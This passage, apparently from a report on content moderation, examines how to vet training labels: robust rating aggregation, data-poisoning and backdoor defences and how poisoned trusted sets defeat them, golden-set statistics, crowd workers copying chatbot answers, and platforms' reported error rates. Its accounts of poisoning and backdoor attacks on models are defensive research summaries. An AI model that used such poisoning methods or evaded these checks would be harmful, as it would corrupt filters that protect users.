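The program builds a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. In each row, it marks the items that the rater would probably put in the top fraction $\beta$, including items the rater never saw. It chooses the marks that best fit the actual ratings while limiting the table's nuclear norm, which roughly measures how many different patterns the rows contain. This limit favors opinions that many raters share. The program can mark only a fraction $\beta$ of the items in each row, so a spammer who gives top ratings to half of them can't outweigh an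 honest rater who gives top ratings to a tenth. The program then finds the rows that best match the checker's ratings, averages them, and turns the average into a final selection.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose half the raters are reliable, half the items are good and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the checker needs to make $\log(40)/(0.5\times0.01)$, or about 740 ratings. Each rater needs to make $1/(0.5\times0.125\times0.0001)$, or 160,000 ratings. At ten seconds per rating, the checker would finish in about two hours, and each rater would work full time for 11 weeks.

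The figures rise steeply if the task gets harder:

| Task | Trusted ratings | Ratings from each rater |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find the good half, with half the raters reliable and a tolerance of 0.1 | 740 | 160,000 |
| The same, with only a fifth of the raters reliable | 920 | 2.5 million |
| The same as the first, with a tolerance of 0.01 | 120,000 | 1.6 billion |
| The same as the first, but find the top 1% of items | 76,000 | 8 million |

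The most encouraging part of the result is that having more hostile raters adds little to the checker's work. But the last two rows are closer to what a platform needs. If every item is either good or bad, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a tenth of the selected items to be bad, while some of the poisoning attacks described earlier succeeded with 1% of the data or less. A platform using the method to find violations would also be looking for a small share of posts, not half of them.

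The theorem assumes as many raters as items. If there are more items than raters, each rater's work grows in proportion. With 1,000 raters and a million posts, each person would have to make 160 million ratings under the first row of the table, which is more than the number of posts.

The reliable raters don't have to match the checker exactly. They can be harsher, for example, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. But the guarantee weakens if their ratings are less informative about quality. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of reliable raters who judge a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. By their formula, keeping the same tolerance would then take 81 times as many ratings from each rater, and about 12 times as many from the checker, as with raters who match the checker on average. Honest raters who all misread a dialect would not count as reliable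 for posts in that dialect.

Steinhardt and colleagues think the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary. They suggest a better method might need about $\log(1/\alpha)/(\min(\alpha,\beta)\epsilon^2)$ ratings from each person (about 140 in the first example), but they have not proved this. The checker's figure can't be reduced as much, because when reliable raters are no more common than good items, any method needs a number of trusted ratings that grows at least as fast as $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$.

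The theorem therefore supports using a small amount of trusted checking to choose between groups of users who disagree. It doesn't give a platform a practical method for cleaning its training data, and it depends on the checker's own ratings being right on average.

### Whether the trusted set is clean

Many defences against poisoning start from a set of examples that the engineers believe to be clean. In *META-SIFT* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues tested what happens to five such defences when poisoned images get into that set:

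| Purpose of the defence | Poisoned images in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find poisoned images | 1 in 100 | Finds 99.95% | Finds 3% |
| Tell backdoored models from clean ones | 10 in 1,000 | Ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly | Ranks 63% correctly |
| Remove a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 in 1,000 | Attack succeeds 13% of the time | Succeeds 82% of the time |
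| Remove a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 in 1,000 | Attack succeeds 19% of the time | Succeeds 63% of the time |
| Train despite false labels | 20 in 100 | Accuracy of 91% | Accuracy of 82% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude from these results that the defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned, but their figures are more mixed. Only one of the five results comes from a set with less than 1% poison, and two come from sets with exactly 1%. The defence against false labels lost nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled, but still did better than the 70% the model achieved with no defence. However, a single bad image among 100 made the first defence useless.

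Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could find poisoned images in a trusted set by inspecting it. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 collections of 1,000 small images. They poisoned 100 images in each, using a different method for each collection. Three annotators inspected each collection and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

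The annotators caught about 92% of the images with false labels and 89% of those where the attacker had changed both the image and the label. But when the attacker had changed only the image, they missed over 86% of the poisoned images, compared with about 90% for someone picking images at random. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

At these rates, inspection would cut the share of falsely labelled images from 10% to about 1%, roughly the level at which three of the five defences failed. The share of subtly altered images with correct labels would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%.

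Zeng and colleagues instead use a program that divides the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Poisoned examples tend to differ from clean ones in ways a model can detect, so they should end up in the second part. The program then picks the examples most likely to be clean. In their tests, it found completely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. They assume that most of the data is clean to begin with.

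### Using a few known poisons

Most of these defences use only clean examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that an expert who inspects data closely enough to confirm that some examples are clean will also find a few poisoned ones, and that the defence should use both. In its main test, their method needed only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.

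A model trained on a separate collection of images first learns to measure how similar two images are. If $s_j$ is a new image's similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, the new image's poison score is

$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how much more the closest matches count. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned images and 0.6 to the 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.83, and the program removes it because the score is at least 0.5. If the image were equally similar to all 22, it would score only 0.09.

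Han and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned but correctly labelled. The method found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average against three kinds of attack meant to make a model misclassify one chosen image. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence, and in at most 5% after the method was applied. It removed no more than 2% of the training data, but a third to a half of the removed images were clean.

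It did less well in other tests. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks, which had succeeded about 90% of the time or more, it reduced the success rate to between 13% and 46%.

The choice of verified examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers picked clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, they needed about five known poisons to find most of the others, and the program threw out 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. A platform might similarly get more from a few verified posts in every language and rule category than from a larger set of mostly English spam.

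Finding the 22 examples also takes more work than checking 22 images. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who never misses a poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. An inspector as unreliable as those in the earlier study would have to inspect well over 1,000. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image ends up among the verified clean ones. They also did not test an attacker who varies the poisoned examples, which could defeat a method based on similarity.

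#### From images to posts

Both studies used images, so their figures may not carry over to written posts. An attacker can change an image's pixels without a person noticing, but a reader can usually see changes to a post's words or characters. People may therefore catch more altered posts than altered images. They could still miss an attack like the one on SpamBayes, where every label was correct.

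False labels may be harder to catch in moderation than we would expect from the 92% figure. The annotators only had to notice that a picture did not match the name of an object, but a false label on a borderline joke can look like an honest difference of opinion. A similarity measure might also group posts by subject and so treat a threat against a mosque and a news report about the threat as similar. Neither study tested these possibilities.

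### The golden set as a release test

A golden set used as a release test, as Bursztein recommends, has to be large enough to contain the problem it is meant to catch. If a problem affects a fraction $p$ of posts, the chance that a random set of $n$ posts contains no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a problem affects one post in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Engineers would need about 3,000 posts to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one example is too few to estimate reliably how often the filter gets such posts wrong. They would need around 30,000 random posts to collect 30 examples.

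Targeted sampling requires much less checking. If the filter mishandles 10% of a kind of post that worries curators, checking 30 such posts has a 96% chance of revealing at least one mistake. Curators could do this for each language, rule and often-targeted group. They still need a random sample, and should report the two results separately, because the combined accuracy on 1,000 random posts and 1,000 difficult ones would not show how well the filter handles either set.

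Targeted sampling finds only problems that someone has thought of, but comparing the old and new filters on the same traffic can reveal others. Bursztein describes three ways to do this. In a dark launch, the new filter scores live posts but its scores have no effect. In an A/B test, it makes real decisions about a small share of traffic. In a backtest, engineers run it on old posts. For checking live traffic, a dark launch is safer than an A/B test because nobody loses a post if the new filter is wrong.

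Such comparisons cover far more posts than a golden set, but they show only where two filters differ, not which one is right. Suppose the filters disagree on 2,000 of a million posts. A moderator could read 200 of those and might discover that the new filter has started flagging invitations from one town's mosque. If both filters make the same mistake, the comparison will miss it, but a golden set can catch it if it includes posts that they get wrong.

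Small golden sets also give imprecise results. If a filter gets 90% of 50 posts right, the usual 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models to label documents, recommends 30 to 50 items for simple labels and says this is enough to detect a change of more than 0.05 in kappa. That seems optimistic, because with 30 items split evenly between two labels, a single changed answer moves kappa by about 0.07. The test could not distinguish a real decline from a chance error on one post.

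The guide's advice about which items to include is more useful for moderation. It recommends adding items near the boundary between two labels, where human labellers might disagree, because a model's answers to these are the most likely to change. It also advises teams to keep a record of each version of the set and to decide in advance how large a change they will accept, which stops them from setting the limit after seeing the results to justify releasing the filter.

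### Why golden sets wear out

A golden set goes out of date when the policy changes, when people start using new words, or when a new kind of abuse appears. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested ways of monitoring safety filters on simulated traffic in which one kind of message grows steadily to as much as 30% of the total. If a filter missed half of such messages, they would lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point on a golden set where they make up 1%, but by 15 points on live traffic where they had grown to 30%. Accuracy measured on the old set would not reflect that change.

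*Case as Judge* describes a system that decides new cases by looking up similar ones in a library of labelled cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases in five rounds. In each round, reviewers rechecked a random 10% of the labels without seeing the earlier answers, and the team accepted a batch only if agreement was above 95%. To keep the library current, the team collects new cases from live moderation in a separate store, where they can't influence decisions. Moderators periodically recheck a sample under the current policy, and a batch can enter the library if at least 95% of the sampled labels match their judgements.

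Checking a sample of each batch is more careful than adding every decision automatically, but it still lets in many errors. A library of 40,000 cases could meet the 95% accuracy standard with 2,000 wrong labels. A batch that falls below the standard can also pass by chance. If 8% of a batch is wrong and moderators check 100 cases, it has an 18% chance of passing. An attacker who corrupted only 1% of the labels would be well within the limit, so the check is better at keeping out careless work than small, deliberate attacks.

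Leakage is a separate problem that occurs when a filter has trained on the examples later used to test it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* acknowledges that it tested WildGuard, a safety filter, partly on items from the filter's own training data. WildGuard therefore missed fewer harmful items than it would in new data, but nobody measured how many fewer. If a filter gets 80% of new posts right but has memorised a fifth of the golden set, it will score 84% on that set.

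Deleting exact copies from the training data does not remove all leakage, because people repost the same text with small changes and engineers sometimes make altered copies of their examples. A curator can reduce this leakage by keeping all versions of a post together in either the training set or the test set, or by testing the filter only on posts newer than its training data.

Engineers can also make a golden set less reliable by using it to choose among many filters, even if they never train on it. Suppose they test 20 filters on the same 200 posts and keep the best. If all 20 are really 90% accurate, the winner will typically score about 94% through luck. Testing the winner on a second golden set, used only for that purpose, would reveal the inflated score. Both sets need new posts from time to time, so trusted people must keep checking posts for as long as the platform uses the filter.

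### Labellers who hand their work to a language model

People paid to label posts can now ask a chatbot for the answers. A chatbot may well be right about clear cases, so a labeller who copies from it will often pass the golden-set questions designed to catch careless workers. If three labellers copy the same chatbot, they all make the same mistakes, so a majority vote won't correct them, and the labellers' perfect agreement makes the labels look unusually reliable.

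#### How common it is

The best direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and did paid tasks on Prolific, a service that recruits research participants. The researchers matched people's chat histories with their Prolific records to see when they had used ChatGPT during a task. About 68% had done so at least once, but only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 involved it.

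Of the 408 workers, 21 produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Removing workers like them would solve much of the problem, but a client would first have to identify them. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for other work. Where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector would not examine because it checks only open-ended text.

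The 1% figure could be too low for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers did not see what people did with other chatbots, and about three-quarters of the participants used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average worker does. The tasks were academic studies of many kinds, so the rate could be quite different among people who label hateful posts all day.

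Other research has found more AI use on particular tasks. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. Writing a summary takes much more effort than choosing a label, so workers may be more tempted to use AI for it. Nine of the surveyed researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

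Companies that buy human judgements to train chatbots have the same problem. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said this happened "all the time". A document for reviewers of contractors' work said to look at the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI detectors, which it called unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst ones. These accounts are anonymous, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

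#### Detecting copied labels

Reviewers can't use writing style to tell whether a chatbot produced a label such as "hateful", as they might with a paragraph. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose having a language model label the same posts, then checking whether the labelers agree with one another in ways that the model's labels can't explain.

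Suppose the model calls 100 posts toxic. Two honest labellers each agree with it about 60 of them, mostly the same 60, so their answers to the same post match 80% of the time. If the program compares their answers to different posts, they match only 52% of the time. The 28-point difference suggests that both labellers are responding to the content of the posts. A third labeller copies the model and calls all 100 posts toxic. This labeller's answers match an honest labeller's 60% of the time whether the program compares the same post or different ones, so the difference is zero.

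Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3,459 social media comments that online workers had labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. For toxicity, the method ranked an honest worker above a cheat 91% of the time on average, compared with 85% for the Dawid-Skene method and 60% for counting agreements. For hatefulness, the figures were 85%, 81% and 66%. In a test where people chose between chatbot answers, the standard methods became much less accurate as more workers copied the model.

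The method worked best when the researchers used the same model as the cheats, but a real client wouldn't know which model that was. Some honest workers scored lower than the average cheat, so a platform that dismissed people based on this score alone would lose good labellers. The models in the test are now old, and a newer one may agree with people in ways that make copying harder to detect.

A more careful cheat could read each post and label it hateful if either they or the chatbot thinks it is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching arbitrary strategies like this may require substantial checking against known answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many tasks, which should help with the small group who use AI most.

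Copied labels do the most harm in a golden set that engineers use to test a language model. If the model gets 10% of posts wrong, and labellers copied its answers for 30% of the set, its measured error rate will be 7% even if all the other labels are correct. One researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group whose answers could be checked at random. Such a group is too expensive for millions of training labels, but a platform could afford it for a golden set of a few thousand posts.

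## What platforms' results show about vetting at scale

A platform with a sound golden set could test whether early vetting is worth the money. Engineers would train the same model twice on one month's reports, votes and moderators' decisions, once using the raw feedback and once after people had checked it. Labellers who had worked on neither version would then judge a sample of each filter's decisions without knowing which filter had made them. The comparison should also account for cost, since the money spent checking 10,000 labels could have bought many more unchecked ones.

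If vetting raised precision from 90% to 92%, the labellers would need to judge about 3,200 removals by each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the effect on recall would take much more reading.

No large platform appears to have published a comparison of filters trained with and without human vetting of the feedback, and EU law doesn't require one. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists what platforms must report, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Those figures describe a finished filter and can't show how much of its performance came from checking the training data.

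### Meta's newer systems

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside contractors to review content. It said that in early tests, one system had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a June report in the Financial Times, language models in Meta's tests made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. Meta expected AI to handle 90% of reviews of some kinds of content by the end of the year.

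The average reduction in mistakes is far smaller than the one Meta had announced for sexual solicitation. Its practical effect also depends on how often human reviewers were wrong. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. An AI that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrong removals would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. If the reviewers had wrongly removed only ten posts, the AI would avoid one or two of those mistakes.

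Meta compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, so a "mistake" here is presumably a decision those reviewers would reject. The figures therefore leave out any errors the reviewers share.

The figures don't isolate the effect of vetting either. They compare a language model with human reviewers, not with the same model trained on better or worse feedback. Heise online reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These are probably better labels than first decisions, since somebody had reopened the case, and they may account for some of the improvement. Testing this would require training another version on first decisions alone. Meta also changed models along the way, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. When Meta defended its moderation in November, it quoted the same 13% and 10% as the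 results of its "latest tests".

#### What employees reported

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian. One had tried several times to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them. Employees said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found it harder to get these mistakes corrected. In June, insiders had made a related complaint to the Financial Times. One said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta rejected the criticism both times.

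The employees were anonymous, their colleagues had lost jobs to the change, and they gave no error rates. They had tried to reach the missing teams, so their accounts are better evidence about those teams than about how often the AI makes mistakes across billions of posts.

Meta and its employees could both be right, because an average can hide a serious decline in smaller languages. For example, if people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, an AI that makes 19% fewer in the languages that account for 95% of decisions, and twice as many in the rest, still makes 13% fewer overall. Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but a system can return an answer in a language without understanding its slang. Meta could answer the criticism by publishing the 13% figure separately for each language.

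### What happened when Meta retrained its reviewers

Some of the best evidence about human checking at Meta is a change in its estimates of how common rule-breaking content is on its apps. Meta bases these estimates on samples that reviewers label. In the third quarter of 2025, the estimates rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributes this largely to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work. Meta gives the same explanation for another rise on Instagram in the following quarter, when the estimate for nudity and sexual activity went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

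If the amount of nudity stayed the same and the new labels were right, the earlier reviewers missed about a third of it. Meta did not report having both groups label the same posts, so some of the rise could be real, and the retrained reviewers could be too strict. Still, a company with years of experience found that training its reviewers differently could change a basic measurement by half. Anyone who calculated a filter's recall from the earlier labels would probably have overestimated it.

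Meta now also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. That would let the company label much larger samples, but if the tool misses the same violations as the filter, the estimates will leave them out. People would have to label part of the sample without AI to catch this.

Reviewers would also have to label the content without seeing the filter's verdict. Suppose they would correct 80 of every 100 wrong flags this way. If they see the verdict first and go along with it in half of those 80 cases, they will correct only 40. The other 60 will enter the training data as human-confirmed violations, compared with 20 if they had not seen the verdict.

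Suggestions can also help reviewers, for instance by pointing them to the few seconds of a long video that may break a rule. Reviewers may defer less to a highlighted passage than to a verdict, since they still have to decide what the passage means. A platform can measure both the help and the deference by showing the suggestion to a random half of reviewers on posts from a golden set, including some that the filter gets wrong. Suggestions that are usually right can raise overall accuracy while making reviewers worse at catching the filter's mistakes, so an average improvement is not enough to call the tool safe.

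### Error rates in the EU reports

The largest platforms have to report on their moderation in the EU every six months, and since July 2025 they have had to follow a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns below show the companies' own figures for their automated systems. The last column is an estimate, calculated from those figures, of how many of the items they cover were violations.

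| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
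| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The estimate works because a filter can be wrong in only two ways. If $v$ is the share of violations, the filter misses $v(1-R)$ of all items and wrongly flags $vR(1-P)/P$ of them, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Together these must equal the share it gets wrong, which is 1 minus the accuracy $A$. Therefore

$$v=\frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)}.$$

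For TikTok, this gives 0.964, meaning that 964 of every 1,000 items would be violations, of which the filter caught 904 and missed 60. The other 36 would be harmless, and it wrongly flagged 22 of them. Far fewer ordinary TikTok videos are violations, so the company probably tested its filter on items that were already under suspicion. Facebook's figures fit a sample in which almost everything was harmless, as on the site itself. TikTok's recall of 93.8%, compared with Facebook's 52%, therefore doesn't show that its filter finds a larger share of the violations on its platform. Facebook may have looked for missed violations in a sample where they were harder to find.

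These estimates assume that each company calculated all three figures from the same items. Snapchat can't have done so in the ordinary way, because the formula gives a share of 145%. A filter with Snapchat's precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding.

YouTube's figures are also odd because they imply that, in a million items, the filter would catch only 16 of about 10,800 violations. A filter that flagged nothing would be just as accurate, at 98.9%. But YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, so the low recall more likely reflects an unusual way of counting than a filter that hardly works.

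A company's own reports can also give different impressions. The EU figures imply that 3% of Instagram's automated removals were wrong. For all removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, Meta put precision at "more than 87%" on Instagram and more than 90% on Facebook, so up to 13% of Instagram's removals were wrong. The figures cover different places and periods, and the worldwide ones include more than automated decisions, so both may be correct. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content that people produced. This rate sounds much better than one removal in ten because it divides the same mistakes by all content, not just by removals.

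#### TikTok's 112 million removals

According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before anyone reviewed it. TikTok reported that 97.6% of the automated decisions were correct, which matches the precision in its EU data. At that rate, about 2.5 million of its 105 million automated removals were mistakes, or nearly 14,000 a day.

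In the previous six months, TikTok (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals. The apparent fourfold increase is misleading because the newer total includes comments for the first time. For the second half of 2025, TikTok's report lists 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the EU's public database, where TikTok must record each decision, contains 169 million. Trujillo and colleagues point out that these two numbers should match.

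The database also doesn't reliably show whether people or machines made the decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation, but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Researchers therefore can't safely use these labels to compare the errors of people and machines.

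### What appeals and early removals leave out

TikTok used to judge how well automated removal worked by the outcomes of users' appeals, which it called "the relevant measure" in its September 2023 report under the DSA (TikTok, 2023). This method misses wrongful removals that nobody contests. For the second half of 2024, TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.1%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. A year later it reported 97.6%, but the EU had changed the reporting rules in between, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the filter got worse.

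TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The rate for the previous quarter was 4.4%, calculated from figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Both rates are well above the 2.4% of automated decisions that TikTok counted as wrong in its EU sample, even though reinstatements leave out mistakes that nobody contested. The filter may work better in Europe than elsewhere, or the people who checked the EU sample may have been less willing to overturn a removal than those who handled the reinstated videos. TikTok could test the second explanation by sending some reinstated videos, without their history, to the people who check the samples.

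The design of an appeals process also affects how many mistakes it finds. The European Commission has provisionally concluded that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let people add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Someone who quoted a slur to condemn it could not explain that in the appeal, and if the appeal failed, the removal would look correct.

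Platforms often quote the share of removals they made before any user reported the post. TikTok's figure was 99.1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and Social Media Today reports 96.3% in a separate account of how the company handles hate speech. This share measures a platform's speed relative to its users, not its accuracy, and wrongful removals can raise it. If a platform correctly removes 1,000 posts, 960 of them before a report, its share is 96%. If it also deletes 1,000 harmless posts that nobody would have reported, its share rises to 98% while its precision falls from 100% to 50%.

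### The people who still check

TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, about 41% fewer, despite adding 64 since late 2025 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*), while its audience kept growing.

If the same number of posts still needed a human decision, a moderator who used to have 60 seconds for each would now have about 35. Fewer posts probably need one now, because automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026. But the posts that filters leave to people tend to be harder and take longer. The EU requires the largest platforms to report their moderators' qualifications and languages. The Commission's summary of the rules does not mention how much time moderators get for each decision, which would be at least as useful for judging the quality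 of their labels.

Moderation in small languages depends on very few people. In 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian who also handled posts in Serbian, and nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish. On a team of six, one illness or resignation removes a sixth of the checking, and a misunderstanding shared by two moderators could affect a third of the labels.

The newer EU reports should make such weaknesses easier to see, because platforms have to give error rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so a filter could do badly in German without much effect on the total. YouTube also listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language or explaining why. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a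 study of 439 million moderation decisions in the EU's database, found that platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe. Uniform enforcement makes it more important to check whether a rule works equally well in each language, though the study doesn't establish that the decisions were wrong.

Poor working conditions are another reason to be careful with human labels. Meta has outsourced moderation to Kenya to save money, and its longtime contractor in Africa, Sama, has a reputation as a "sweatshop" because it mistreated poorly paid staff, according to Harrison Dupré. These moderators had to keep some of the internet's most disturbing material off Meta's apps. Exhausted or distressed people are likely to make more mistakes, though these accounts do not measure how many more.

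Staff cuts also reduce the supply of new labels. If reviewers see only appeals and cases that are hard for AI to classify, the platform will also need to give them random posts, as OpenAI did when it chose texts to label.

### How far to automate

The case for more automation is strongest for fraud. Meta says one of its new systems stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another detected an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person who saw only one of these signs might not have found it suspicious. Automation can also spare people from looking at graphic images all day, and it can respond overnight when drug sellers change their vocabulary.

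Fraud is easier to check than speech, however. The owner of a stolen account will usually confirm the theft, so engineers eventually learn whether the system was right, whereas no later event settles whether a joke about a religion was hateful. Results from fraud are therefore weak evidence that the same systems can replace people in judging speech. Some of the fraud results are also indirect. Meta says user reports about its most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, which could mean that there were fewer impostors, that they were better hidden, or that users had given up reporting them.

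Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denies that this is the reason. Its motive doesn't affect whether the systems work, but a company that saves money by cutting reviewers has less incentive to pay for checks that might show it needs them.

Supporters of human review don't necessarily expect to reverse the move to automation. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, for the EFF, accept in their title that automation is permanent and argue that accountability has to keep pace with it. They introduce their recommendations with leaked Meta documents about errors by algorithms meant to detect terrorist content. Others want people to keep more of the work. Burne (2026), in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, reports that a former Meta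 trainer told the Irish Examiner that human reviewers remain essential.

A reviewer's mistake affects only the posts that reviewer sees, but a language model that misreads a rule can make the same mistake in every similar case, on every app that uses it, until somebody notices. Bugs can spread the same way, and in late 2025 one briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed. However, engineers can change all of a model's later decisions with one correction, while retraining thousands of reviewers takes much longer. The danger therefore depends on how soon someone finds the mistake, and the employees who could not reach their colleagues at Meta were describing a failure at that step.

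Meta says people will still make the most serious decisions, including the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. This is hard to reconcile with Constantin's July 2026 report that people who wrongly lost accounts could often appeal only to more AI. The Oversight Board, which published guidance in October on using language models in moderation, may be able to clarify what happens in practice. Meta says the Board will review how the company disables accounts, which it has not done before.

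Regular human checks of automated decisions would take little work compared with reviewing every post. TikTok could check one in every 1,000 of the 105 million automated removals it made in the EU in the second half of 2025. At one minute each, 105,000 posts would take 1,750 hours, or about two full-time moderators for six months. If TikTok divided the sample equally among the 24 official languages, it could estimate its precision in each to within about half a percentage point, though it would have to find people who could check posts in Maltese and Irish. Harder cases would take longer, and a second opinion on every post would double the work, but that would still occupy only a handful of TikTok's 3,738 moderators.
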